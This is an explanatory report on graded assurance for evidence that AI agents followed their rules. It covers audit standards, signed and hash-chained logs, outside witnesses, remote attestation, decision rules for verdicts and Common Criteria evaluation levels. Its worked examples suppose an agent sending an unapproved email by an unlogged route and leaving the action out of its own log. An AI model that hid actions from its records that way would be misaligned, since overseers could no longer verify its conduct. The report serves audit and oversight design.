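# Graded assurance levels for evidence that AI systems followed their rules

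## What an assurance level tells you

An assurance level grades how much people can rely on a piece of evidence. Auditors and security laboratories have used such levels for decades, and in 2026 researchers proposed several for AI systems and the companies that develop them. These levels are needed because outsiders can rarely watch an AI system at work. A regulator, buyer or insurer must usually decide how far to believe a statement that the system followed some rule, based on whatever records the company handed over.

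*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, such as an email account. Suppose two firms run such an agent under the same rule: a person must approve every email with an attachment before the agent sends it. Both firms state that their agent followed the rule throughout March. Firm A offers the log that its own agent software wrote. Firm B offers a similar log, but every hour two outside organisations signed a short fingerprint of the log as it then stood, and in April an outside auditor compared the entries with the delivery records of an email provider that Firm B does not control.

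A reader of Firm A's log can conclude that Firm A's software produced a record in which every email had its approval. This is useful evidence, since most firms have no reason to falsify a routine log. But the file would look the same if the agent had sent an unapproved email and the software had left it out, or if an employee had deleted the entry afterwards. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes that in a self-report of this kind "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares such a log to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and contrasts it with the flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

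From Firm B's log, the reader can also conclude that nobody has rewritten the entries since the outsiders signed, and that the emails in the log match the ones the provider delivered. But an email sent by another route would appear in neither the log nor the provider's records, and no log shows whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the attachment.

Firm B did not necessarily behave better than Firm A. Firm A may have followed its rule perfectly, and Firm B's log may show that its agent broke its rule.

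### Strictness, verdict and evidence

How strict a rule is, whether an AI system followed it, and how good the evidence is can each vary without the others changing. People who discuss AI compliance often confuse the three.

An assurance level does not measure how strict a rule is. Firm B could loosen its rule so that a manager approves a list of recipients once a month and the agent may then send them anything, or tighten it so that each approval must name the recipient and the exact file. Excellent evidence that the agent followed the loose rule would still show only that it followed a loose rule. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which proposes its own grading scheme, says that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides "only well-attested irrelevance" and that no grade certifies a system as safe, correct or compliant.

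The verdict is whether the agent kept the rule. Zhao allows three verdicts: the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The third matters because records are often missing, and a missing record is different from finding a violation or finding none.

The assurance level rates only the evidence, so a finding that a system broke its rules can have a high level. For example, if Firm B's signed log and the provider's delivery records both show an email to a journalist, and a complete list of approvals has none for it, there is strong evidence of a violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that an AI company's safeguards are very poor. The paper's examples are mostly favourable because Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and company to work together,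 and the company to fix problems before the results are published. That expectation is sensible, but if nearly all published high-assurance findings are favourable, readers will start to treat a high level as a sign of good conduct.

Some schemes also mix the two by design. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, rates safeguards on a four-step ladder. A safeguard reaches the third step, "observed", only if its measured effectiveness meets thresholds that the evaluators set in advance. A safeguard that misses its threshold stays on the step below, along with safeguards that nobody has measured. This rule stops a team from claiming credit for a failed test, but a reader who sees only the lower label cannot tell an untested safeguard from one that failed.

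### What kind of rule, and what carries the level

The rule in the example is a permission policy, which sets out what one agent may do and with whose approval. Assurance levels can also apply to broader rules. Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which commits the company to certain tests and safeguards before it trains or releases more capable models. Laws also set such rules. For instance, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Companies or governments might also agree to limit training, for example by capping the computing power used to train any single model.

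Different kinds of rules need different evidence. Compliance with an approval rule can be checked by counting a few thousand emails on a mail server. Checking a training limit requires evidence of what happened inside data centres whose owners may have strong reasons to hide it. A verdict on one kind of rule also does not settle whether another was followed. An agent can comply with every line of its firm's permission policy while the firm breaks the law, because the policy was too weak.

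A level may apply to a single record, a single safeguard, or a whole audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary they would withstand. The agent's own account of its actions gets 0. A log gets 1 if the agent cannot alter it but the agent's provider can. Records get 3 if they would resist even an attempt to fabricate them before they were sealed.

The ladder in *R-BED* is a case of levels for a safeguard, or "control" in auditors' language. Applied to the approval step in the email example, it would run as follows:

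- L0, present: the approval step exists and someone has documented it.
- L1, designed: a reviewer has confirmed that it works outside the model's judgment, that the agent has no way around it, and that it blocks emails when it breaks down.
- L2, observed: tests under stated conditions, including attempts to defeat it, meet thresholds fixed beforehand.
- L3, verified: an independent party has checked the evidence from those tests.

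Some schemes grade whole audits. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of an entire company. The highest level is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation.

A level assigned to one of these objects does not apply to the others. Firm B's approval step might reach L3 but write its approvals to a file that any administrator can edit. Or a well-protected log might record the decisions of an approval step that nobody has ever tried to defeat. A statement such as "our agent has level 3 assurance" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the firm says which object the level applies to.

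### Limited and reasonable assurance

The most widely used set of levels has only two, and it is older than any of these schemes. It comes from professional auditing, where the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements. The standard is general enough to cover greenhouse gas reports, compliance with a law, or the conduct of an AI agent.

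Both levels are based on engagement risk, which is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information under examination is materially misstated. A misstatement is material if it is large or serious enough to matter to the people who will use the report. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a greater risk and does less work, but still enough to raise a reader's confidence by a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

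For limited assurance on the email rule, an auditor might interview the team that runs the agent, check whether the monthly totals of emails and approvals are plausible when compared, and open a few entries. For reasonable assurance, the same auditor would test the approval step, obtain delivery records from the email provider, and trace many more emails back to their approvals.

The quickest way for a reader to tell which level of assurance a report gives is the wording of its conclusion. A reasonable assurance conclusion is stated positively, as in one of the IAASB's model sentences, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor uses a double negative, writing that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity failed to comply. An auditor who looked at very little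 could truthfully write this, so the standard requires the auditor to summarise the procedures and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

When the auditor finds a serious and pervasive misstatement, the model wording for an adverse conclusion is the same at both levels. It states flatly that the company's account of its compliance is not fair. Even a thin search can turn up a violation, but it may also miss one, so the level matters most to a reader when the conclusion is favorable. When the auditor cannot get enough evidence either way, they can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a disclaimer), or withdraw. A disclaimer is roughly equivalent to Zhao's "undecidable".

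Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage, because the level an auditor plans to obtain ordinarily can't be quantified. Under the standard, limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can differ greatly in how much confidence they justify. A single report may also give reasonable assurance on one aspect of its subject and limited assurance on another.

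The two-level vocabulary already applies to a major AI product. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function now falls under the Act's duties of risk assessment, mitigation and independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, meaning "a high, but not absolute, level of confidence" that they have missed no misstatement. The regulation fixes this level in advance, but the conclusion itself may be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

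### Signatures, hash chains, witnesses and attestation

Much of the evidence about AI agents consists of computer records, and a few technical tools determine how far a reader can trust those records.

The basic ingredient is the hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. The formula's designers chose it so that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, which lets the hash identify the file.

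A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer combines the file's hash with the key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that this key signed this file. If Firm A signs its log, an outsider who alters the log before it reaches the reader will invalidate the signature. But Firm A can still sign a false log. According to Sokolov, the signature on an agent's record proves that it was made with a key the agent's software holds, but not what that software was.

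In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an employee edits entry 19, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 20. Correcting entry 20 breaks the match with entry 21, and so on to the end of the log, so a partial edit is easy to detect. But anyone who holds the whole log can recompute every later entry, which takes a computer moments for an ordinary log. A chain that only Firm A holds therefore does little to protect a reader from tampering by Firm A. Jan (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, concludes that a log within the operator's own domain may reveal tampering but still requires readers to trust the operator. Relying on that trust fails once the operator is a party to the dispute, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out about cloud logging services.

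Outside parties called witnesses deal with this problem by signing the current state of a log, as the two organisations did for Firm B every hour. Because the newest hash depends on all the entries before it, signing that hash fixes the entire history up to that moment. If Firm B later rewrites an entry from before the signature, its log will no longer match what the witness signed. Having several witnesses also guards against a split view, in which an operator shows one version of the log to the auditor and another to the customer. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, independent witnesses must jointly sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, so the operator would have to get them to sign both versions. Witnesses don't need to read the log. They vouch for its integrity (nobody has changed it since they signed) but not its completeness (every relevant event is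 in it).

The remaining tools concern the machine that writes the log. A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a processor, designed so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter what runs inside. Firm B could run its logging program there and use remote attestation to prove to an outsider that it had done so and that the program was genuine. In remote attestation, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and sends it to someone who knows what it should be.

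Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the parties in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The attester produces the evidence. The verifier compares it with reference values, which are fingerprints of known good software, and with endorsements, in which someone, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device and its key. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides what to do. The document's analogy is a passport. A citizen (attester) submits a birth certificate and other papers to the passport office (verifier), which issues a passport. The immigration desk (relying party) then lets the traveller in without examining the birth certificate.

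The same roles apply without special hardware. For Firm B, the email provider is an attester, the auditor who compares the records is the verifier, and a customer who reads the auditor's report is the relying party. Firm A writes and vouches for its own log, so it is both attester and verifier, and its customer has no independent check to rely on.

Sokolov tested remote attestation for an agent's record on a single workstation with a simulated security chip. The verifier sent a fresh random number, and the chip signed it together with the machine's measurements and a hash of the action's outcome. The verifier detected a mismatch when Sokolov changed the measurement that represented the AI model. It also rejected an old signed measurement replayed against a new random number, because it was out of date, and a forged outcome, because it did not match the signature. Because the chip was simulated,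 the trial demonstrates the procedure but does not test the strength of real hardware.

Even with real hardware, attestation shows which software ran, but not whether a person approved the email. It also shifts trust from the operator to other parties. The verifier has to believe the manufacturer's statements about its own chips, and the relying party has to believe that the verifier is independent.

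## Writing the rule as a claim that records can settle

Nobody can grade a record before knowing what it has to prove. Suppose a firm signs every entry in its agent's log, but the entries have no field for approvals. The log may be good evidence that the agent kept a rule against emailing a certain domain, but even with the signatures it can't show whether the agent kept a rule that requires approval. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this point in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds.

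Another reason to write the claim first is that once both sides have seen the records, each can pick the reading of the rule that suits it. A firm that finds no approvals for its weekly mailings could decide that the rule never covered mailings, and no one could prove it wrong from a loosely worded rule.

### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when its author has specified four things:

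- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which sets out what findings lead to what verdict.

ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before an auditor accepts an engagement, and these conditions can be adapted to claims about AI systems. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet them because it doesn't define "safe", so there is nothing to check the logs against. "A person approves every external email" is better, but it doesn't specify which emails count, what period it covers, or what an approval is.

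In Zhao's worked example, the firm with the document agent makes that second statement. Its rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues after a signed-in person approves it. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the person must approve it before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

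Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, and the authorisation server writes the grant log. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which writes a delivery log and computes its own hash of each attachment.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It omits emails without attachments, accepts batch approvals, and covers one month under one version of the policy. A reader who sees only the verdict and the original statement will think the verdict covers more than it does, so Zhao advises firms to keep the full worksheet with the published claim.

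P-7 requires a grant because a click in the agent's own chat window is weak evidence of approval. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They want the agent to pass the question to the authorisation server, which could, for example, send a notification to the person's phone. But their draft leaves the policy and the compliance test to each deployment, so somebody at the firm still has to write P-7.

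Other claims need different decision rules. If a vendor claims that an evaluation shows its tool catches agents with more privileges than they need, Zhao would ask for the exact version evaluated, results for each source of test data, and a comparison with a trivial method. In one such benchmark, a set of five security rules had a pooled score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. A method that flagged everything scored 0.601. The rules beat it on four of the six data sources and scored slightly lower on the other two, so the pooled score alone would suggest a much stronger claim than the full results support.

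### The three verdicts

The claim is contradicted when the required records show that at least one action in its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

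*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) puts the same idea in a form that is easier to test. It considers every run of the system that could have produced exactly the records at hand. If all of those runs break the rule, the records establish a violation. If none do, the records rule out a violation. If only some do, it is unknown whether a violation occurred.

Removing records can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it, because more possible runs are consistent with fewer records. An assessor can check their method by hiding part of the evidence and judging again. If the verdict changes from "supported" to "contradicted", they have been treating missing records as proof that something did not happen.

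Han ran this check on a language model acting as the assessor. Of 1,536 packages of evidence, 768 were too thin to support a firm verdict, but with a generic prompt the model gave one for 576 of them. It also reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons where Han had only deleted records. When the prompt spelled out what counted as a violation and which records could establish it, the model gave a firm verdict for 53 of 533 thin packages and never reversed one. The figures for the detailed prompt cover only the 78% of packages that the model finished, and the unfinished ones were not a random sample, so Han calls the comparison "inconclusive". The gap is still large, and it suggests that anyone who uses an AI assessor should give it the decision rule in writing.

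Records are needed even when the outcome is good, because a right answer doesn't show that the system followed the rule. In 72 runs, Han deliberately broke the rule about which reports the agents could count as evidence, and the system still reached the right answer in 43 of them.

### The March emails

Zhao works through the March claim in five states of evidence, each with different records, all invented for teaching. In state A the auditor has seen only the agent's settings, while in the other four the auditor examines particular emails.

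| State | Agent log | Grant log | Mail gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | Not available | Not available | Not available | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Cites a grant, with recipient and attachment hash | A user approved that grant for the same recipient and hash | Delivery to that recipient with a matching hash | This email complied |
| C: email tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, and no grant covers the email | Delivery to an outside address with a matching hash | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
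| D: email tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier linking the entry to other records | Lost for that hour | Deliveries only, so it cannot supply a grant | This email undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | Three emails, and the signatures verify | No matching grant | Four emails from the agent's account | The fourth email undecidable |

The settings in state A allow the agent to email any domain and include an approval step. They show what the agent could do in March but don't record what it did.

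In states C and D, no one can find a grant for the email, but the grant log is complete only in C. Any grant for tx-23, which went to a press address on 6 March, would therefore be in the log. For tx-31, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log when it moved its storage. A grant may have been lost with it, so an auditor who reported a violation would be guessing. The auditor can still report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict.

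In state E, the auditor doesn't know who sent the email. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. But people at the firm use the same account, and if one of them sent the email, P-7 does not apply. The auditor could tell who sent it if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it.

The March claim covers every email, so one violation, tx-23, is enough to contradict it. Without tx-23, the claim would still lack support until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant. The verdict does not establish that the user did not want to send the email, or that the firm broke any law.

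A claim with the word "every" in it fails on a single exception, so one unapproved email among 5,000 gives the same verdict as 4,000 of them. Professional auditors handle this with materiality, which Zhao leaves aside along with sampling. A firm could instead write a tolerance into the decision rule, as long as it does so before anyone looks at the records.

### Two histories with the same log

The main theoretical argument in Zhao's chapter concerns what a log can prove when the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes the log.

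Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant. If the agent sent only those emails, the claim is true. If it also sent a third email, c, without a grant and left it out of the log, the claim is false, but the log is identical.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

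Zhao derives three corollaries from this, the first of which concerns coverage. If, whatever actually happened, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside the audited party's control, then no sound rule can ever return "supported". The proof is that adding the forbidden action to a history in which the claim is true makes the claim false but leaves all those records unchanged. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the extra action would have changed. This usually comes from a second writer, a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In the March case, the second writer is the mail gateway. Comparing the two logs in both directions tests whether each logged email went out and whether each email that went out was logged.

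The same reasoning applies to authorisation. If the policy requires a person to approve each action along with its details, and the independent records lack such an approval for some action, the claim that the policy was followed cannot be supported, because the agent's log could contain an approval that nobody gave. The same problem arises when an independent record omits a required detail. If the grant log omitted the attachment's hash, for example, an approval of one document would look the same as an approval of another.

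The last corollary is that signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses cannot fix a log that fails the coverage condition, because an email that never entered the log changes none of the signed entries. The chain in state E verifies, and it would still verify if the agent had left ten emails out. In *Hearsay*, an experiment Zhao cites, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

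Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. Refuting the March claim takes one authenticated email and a grant log that is complete for the period in which someone could have approved it. For a simple prohibition, such as "the agent never emails a competitor", a single delivery record would be enough. Supporting a claim requires independent evidence that would have exposed any violation. That evidence is necessary but not sufficient, since the gateway log covers everything only if no email can leave by another route. This asymmetry should affect how buyers read vendors' claims, because a vendor with only its own signed logs cannot get the verdict "supported", even if it is honest.

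### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter or forge those writers' records, and that an approval under a person's account comes from that person. A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

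The assumption about invented actions matters most for contradiction. In state C, the gateway proves that someone sent the email, but only the agent's own log identifies the agent as the sender. An employee who had leaked a document to the press and could write to that log might add a false entry to blame the agent. The contradiction would then no longer follow.

Errors in the independent records can make the verdict wrong in either direction. If the gateway fails to record the delivery of an unapproved email, the auditor may wrongly find the claim supported. If the grant log has lost a grant and everyone believes the log is complete, the auditor may wrongly find a violation. And if a colleague approves a grant from someone else's unlocked laptop, the records will consistently show an approval that the laptop's owner never gave.

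The assumption I would expect outsiders to dispute is independence.

In the March case, the firm's own IT and identity teams run the gateway and the authorisation server. Zhao counts them as independent because the team behind the agent does not control them. That may satisfy the firm's board, but a regulator or customer might reasonably treat the whole firm as the audited party. None of the three records would then be independent, and the verdict could not be "supported". An outside email provider, like the one Firm B uses, would remove this objection for deliveries but not for approvals.

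Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, describes the same difficulty with databases. This draft standard compares the receipts that a gateway issues for each access with the database's own activity counters, to find accesses that bypassed the gateway. Doğru concedes that one company often runs both the gateway and the database, and can then suppress the counters. The draft cannot prevent this suppression, but it makes some of it visible, since a counter that goes backwards invalidates the whole comparison and the operator has to publish what it excluded.

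Honest writers' records can disagree too, because their clocks may differ. In one case Doğru measured, a three-second difference between the two clocks made an ordinary access look like a bypass. The draft therefore has the operator declare in advance how far the clocks may drift apart. If the operator declares no limit, the affected items count as indeterminate. The March claim needs a similar limit. The user approved the grant for tx-19 at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, so a five-second clock error could put the approval after the delivery and make a compliant email look like a violation.

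### Declaring what a record covers

A record can be genuine and unaltered and still cover less than its reader assumes. Suppose a program downloads a web page, stops at a size limit, and signs a hash of what it has. The hash is correct and the signature is valid, but they cover only the first part of the page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements of this problem by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Certisyn keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses, which it had observed 4,734 times in total. Hillier excluded 82 addresses because the reading may have been partial. For 74 of them, the program had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, which was its limit, and the other 8 went over the limit once decompressed. Separately, the hashes of 298 pages had changed between observations. The length had stayed the same in 294 of them, so a check that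 compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. These figures show that such failures happen in records that would pass every test of integrity, but they come from one company's register of web pages and do not measure how often agent logs are cut short.

Ghanem and Al-Bander respond with a declared-scope rule. Every record that a conclusion depends on must state whether the observation finished, what population it was drawn from, and what the record's writer left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, the auditor may use the record only as evidence about what was observed, whatever its grade. The audit report states what share of the records its conclusions depend on declare their scope.

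Scope is rightly kept separate from the 0 to 3 grade for evidence, because how much a record covers doesn't determine how well it resists tampering. Someone can alter a complete record, and special hardware can accurately attest an incomplete one.

For the March claim, the grant log's declaration would list the hour of records the firm lost, so the auditor would know before looking at tx-31 that no verdict on it was possible. The gateway's declaration would give the dates of the export and any items it left out, such as calendar invitations with files attached.

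### Rules that call for judgement

Some rules are hard to write as claims that records can settle. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural rules, which a machine can check from the fields of a record, and leave open what to do with a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". An auditor with the full text of every email would still have difficulty checking this rule, because whether a detail identifies the customer depends on who reads the email and what they already know. A job title and a town, for example, may identify a customer to a neighbour but to nobody else.

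An assessor can sometimes check a narrower rule instead of the original. Doğru's draft, for example, defines a signed statement that lists the kinds of data a gateway masked before release, such as phone numbers or national identity numbers, and how many of each it masked. With such statements and a second record of what left the gateway, a firm could claim that in March it masked every phone number its filter recognised. This claim is useful but does not settle the original rule, because the count omits any kind of data the policy does not list, and a reader may still identify the customer from what remains. The assessor should report the verdict on the narrower rule separately and still report the original as undecidable.

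The alternative is to have a person make the judgement and record it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that such a record should answer, including who decided, which rule they applied and how, what material they used, how far the decision reaches, what it does not establish, and where someone can challenge it. For the customer rule, a reviewer might record that a reader outside the customer's company could not identify anyone from an email, and add that this does not establish whether colleagues could. The firm could then make an auditable claim that a named reviewer reached and recorded such a decision for every email in March. An audit could support that claim without establishing whether the reviewer was right.

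Existing records of judgement often fall short of this. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted a user's content or account, as EU law requires. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the rule applied, so a reader would have had little to challenge. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its coding.

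Software can check little more than the form of a decision record. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. The basic format check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had defects such as an empty answer or a reference to evidence that the record did not list. Stricter checks caught those too, though Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects. A well-formed but false record passed every check. To find out whether a reviewer read the emails and applied the cited rule, the assessor has to open the emails or find a second record that the reviewer did not write.

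## Common Criteria: levels that grade the depth of evaluation

The March claim depends on a mail gateway that records every delivery in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. Somebody has to check that the gateway's software does this. Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of such products. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) grade how deeply a laboratory examined the product.

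The governments that recognise each other's certificates publish the standard as CC:2022, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the same text as ISO/IEC 15408. In April 2026, ISO issued a second edition of the part that defines the levels. The new edition keeps all seven levels. Its foreword, reprinted in Slovenia's national edition (SIST, 2026), lists only revised terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes.

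### How an evaluation runs

To get the gateway certified, its maker would first decide which part of the product the laboratory will examine. The standard calls this part the target of evaluation. It might include the software that delivers emails and writes the log, but not the web page where administrators search the log. Everything else belongs to the operational environment, and the laboratory takes the maker's assumptions about that environment as given.

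The maker then writes a security target, the document that sets out its claims about the product. A laboratory examines the product only against this document, as Patel (2026) stresses in *SoK*, a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong.

A security target contains functional requirements, which describe what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which describe how the maker and the laboratory must show that it does so. A functional requirement might be that the gateway records the time and recipient of each delivery, or that only named administrators can delete entries. Assurance requirements might include handing over design documents or testing every interface. An EAL is a package of assurance requirements only, so the gateway could earn a high EAL even if its log omitted attachment hashes, which would make the log useless for the March claim.

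To make products comparable, governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for a category such as network devices. The United States has dropped EALs from its own scheme and instead requires every product in a category to match the same profile exactly, which also specifies the tests.

The maker hires and pays the laboratory. In Canada, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, laboratories need accreditation under ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. A government certification body oversees their technical work and publishes the result. An evaluator sets up the product following the maker's instructions, then tests the claims. In one of Patel's examples, the security target lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds nine on the device.

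The laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential. Buyers can read only the security target and a certification report, so they rely on a verifier whose evidence they mostly cannot see. Some of that evidence is also weaker than it looks. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the captured traffic shows that the connection closed but not why, so the evaluator has to record the reason in notes. An auditor who wants to show that an agent's approval step refused an email for the right reason will face the same problem.

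### What each level adds

Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels as follows. The last column gives the attack potential, which is the standard's term for how strong an attacker the product must resist.

| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic interface description and user guidance | The laboratory tests the product against its specification | Basic (search of public sources) |
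| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design and security architecture | The laboratory also confirms a sample of the maker's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More detailed architectural design | The maker's tests cover the security functions more completely | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design and source code, part of which the laboratory analyses | As EAL3 | Enhanced-Basic |
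| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design with well-structured internals | Tests reach individual modules | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | More rigorous analysis of test coverage | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and high-level design | The laboratory confirms all of the maker's tests | High |

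A laboratory can do an EAL1 evaluation without the maker's help, but from EAL2 up the maker must supply design information and test results. EAL3 adds checks on the maker's development environment, which give some confidence that nobody tampered with the product before release. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. Above EAL4, a maker usually has to design the product with the evaluation in mind.

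A semi-formal description uses a restricted language with defined meanings, such as a diagram of the states a program can be in. A formal one uses mathematical logic, so an evaluator can check proofs about it. EAL7 suits only products with narrow security functions, because formal analysis of anything larger is too difficult. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the high levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the program that implements it.

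A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the maker added an assurance requirement from outside the level or replaced one with a stricter version. The maker has to justify the change. The standard does not allow an "EAL4 minus" with a requirement missing. A buyer learns little from the plus alone, because products with very different additions can all be EAL4+. One maker might add a procedure for fixing reported flaws, which is a common addition and involves no extra attack on the product. Another might raise the vulnerability analysis to the strength that EAL6 requires.

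### Scoring an attack

The attacker column comes from a separate scale for vulnerability analysis, which runs from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (VAN.1 to VAN.5). EAL1 includes VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include VAN.2, EAL4 includes VAN.3, EAL5 includes VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include VAN.5.

The evaluator looks for ways to break the product and scores the effort that each successful attack takes. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) provides the point values. Suppose the laboratory manages to extract the secret key with which the gateway's hardware signs its log:

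| Factor | What the attack took | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Between one and two months | 7 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents that the maker shares only under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a day's access and fewer than ten devices | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised tools that an attacker can buy | 4 |
| Total | | 21 |

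The evaluator then looks up the total:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

With 21 points, the gateway can meet VAN.4 but fails VAN.5, so it could still earn EAL5 but not EAL6. A single successful attack below the required score fails the product, so the result depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack the laboratory finds.

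In the methodology's worked example, users of a terminal choose a number of at least four digits, without repeated digits or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 four-digit possibilities. A lock after repeated failures limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. Someone with no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment can do this at an unguarded terminal, so the attack scores only 1 and the product fails every level.

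Scores can also fall after the evaluation. If the expert who extracted the gateway's key publishes the method, a competent technician might repeat the attack within a week. Time would then score 1, expertise 3 and knowledge 0, while opportunity and equipment would stay at 1 and 4. The total would drop from 21 to 9, and the device would fail even VAN.1. An AI system that guided a novice through the attack could lower the score in the same way.

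According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, the general scale combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of repeating it, while the smartcard scale scores them separately. Scoring them separately matters more for networked products, because an attacker who has found a method may be able to use it remotely on thousands of devices. According to the methodology, its point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

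### One boundary, one version, one configuration

Because the maker chooses the boundary and the claims, it can exclude a difficult problem from the evaluation by assuming the problem will not occur. In an example from Janovsky and colleagues, the certification report for a network camera states that attackers have "no chance" to connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, even though a buyer would expect many attacks there.

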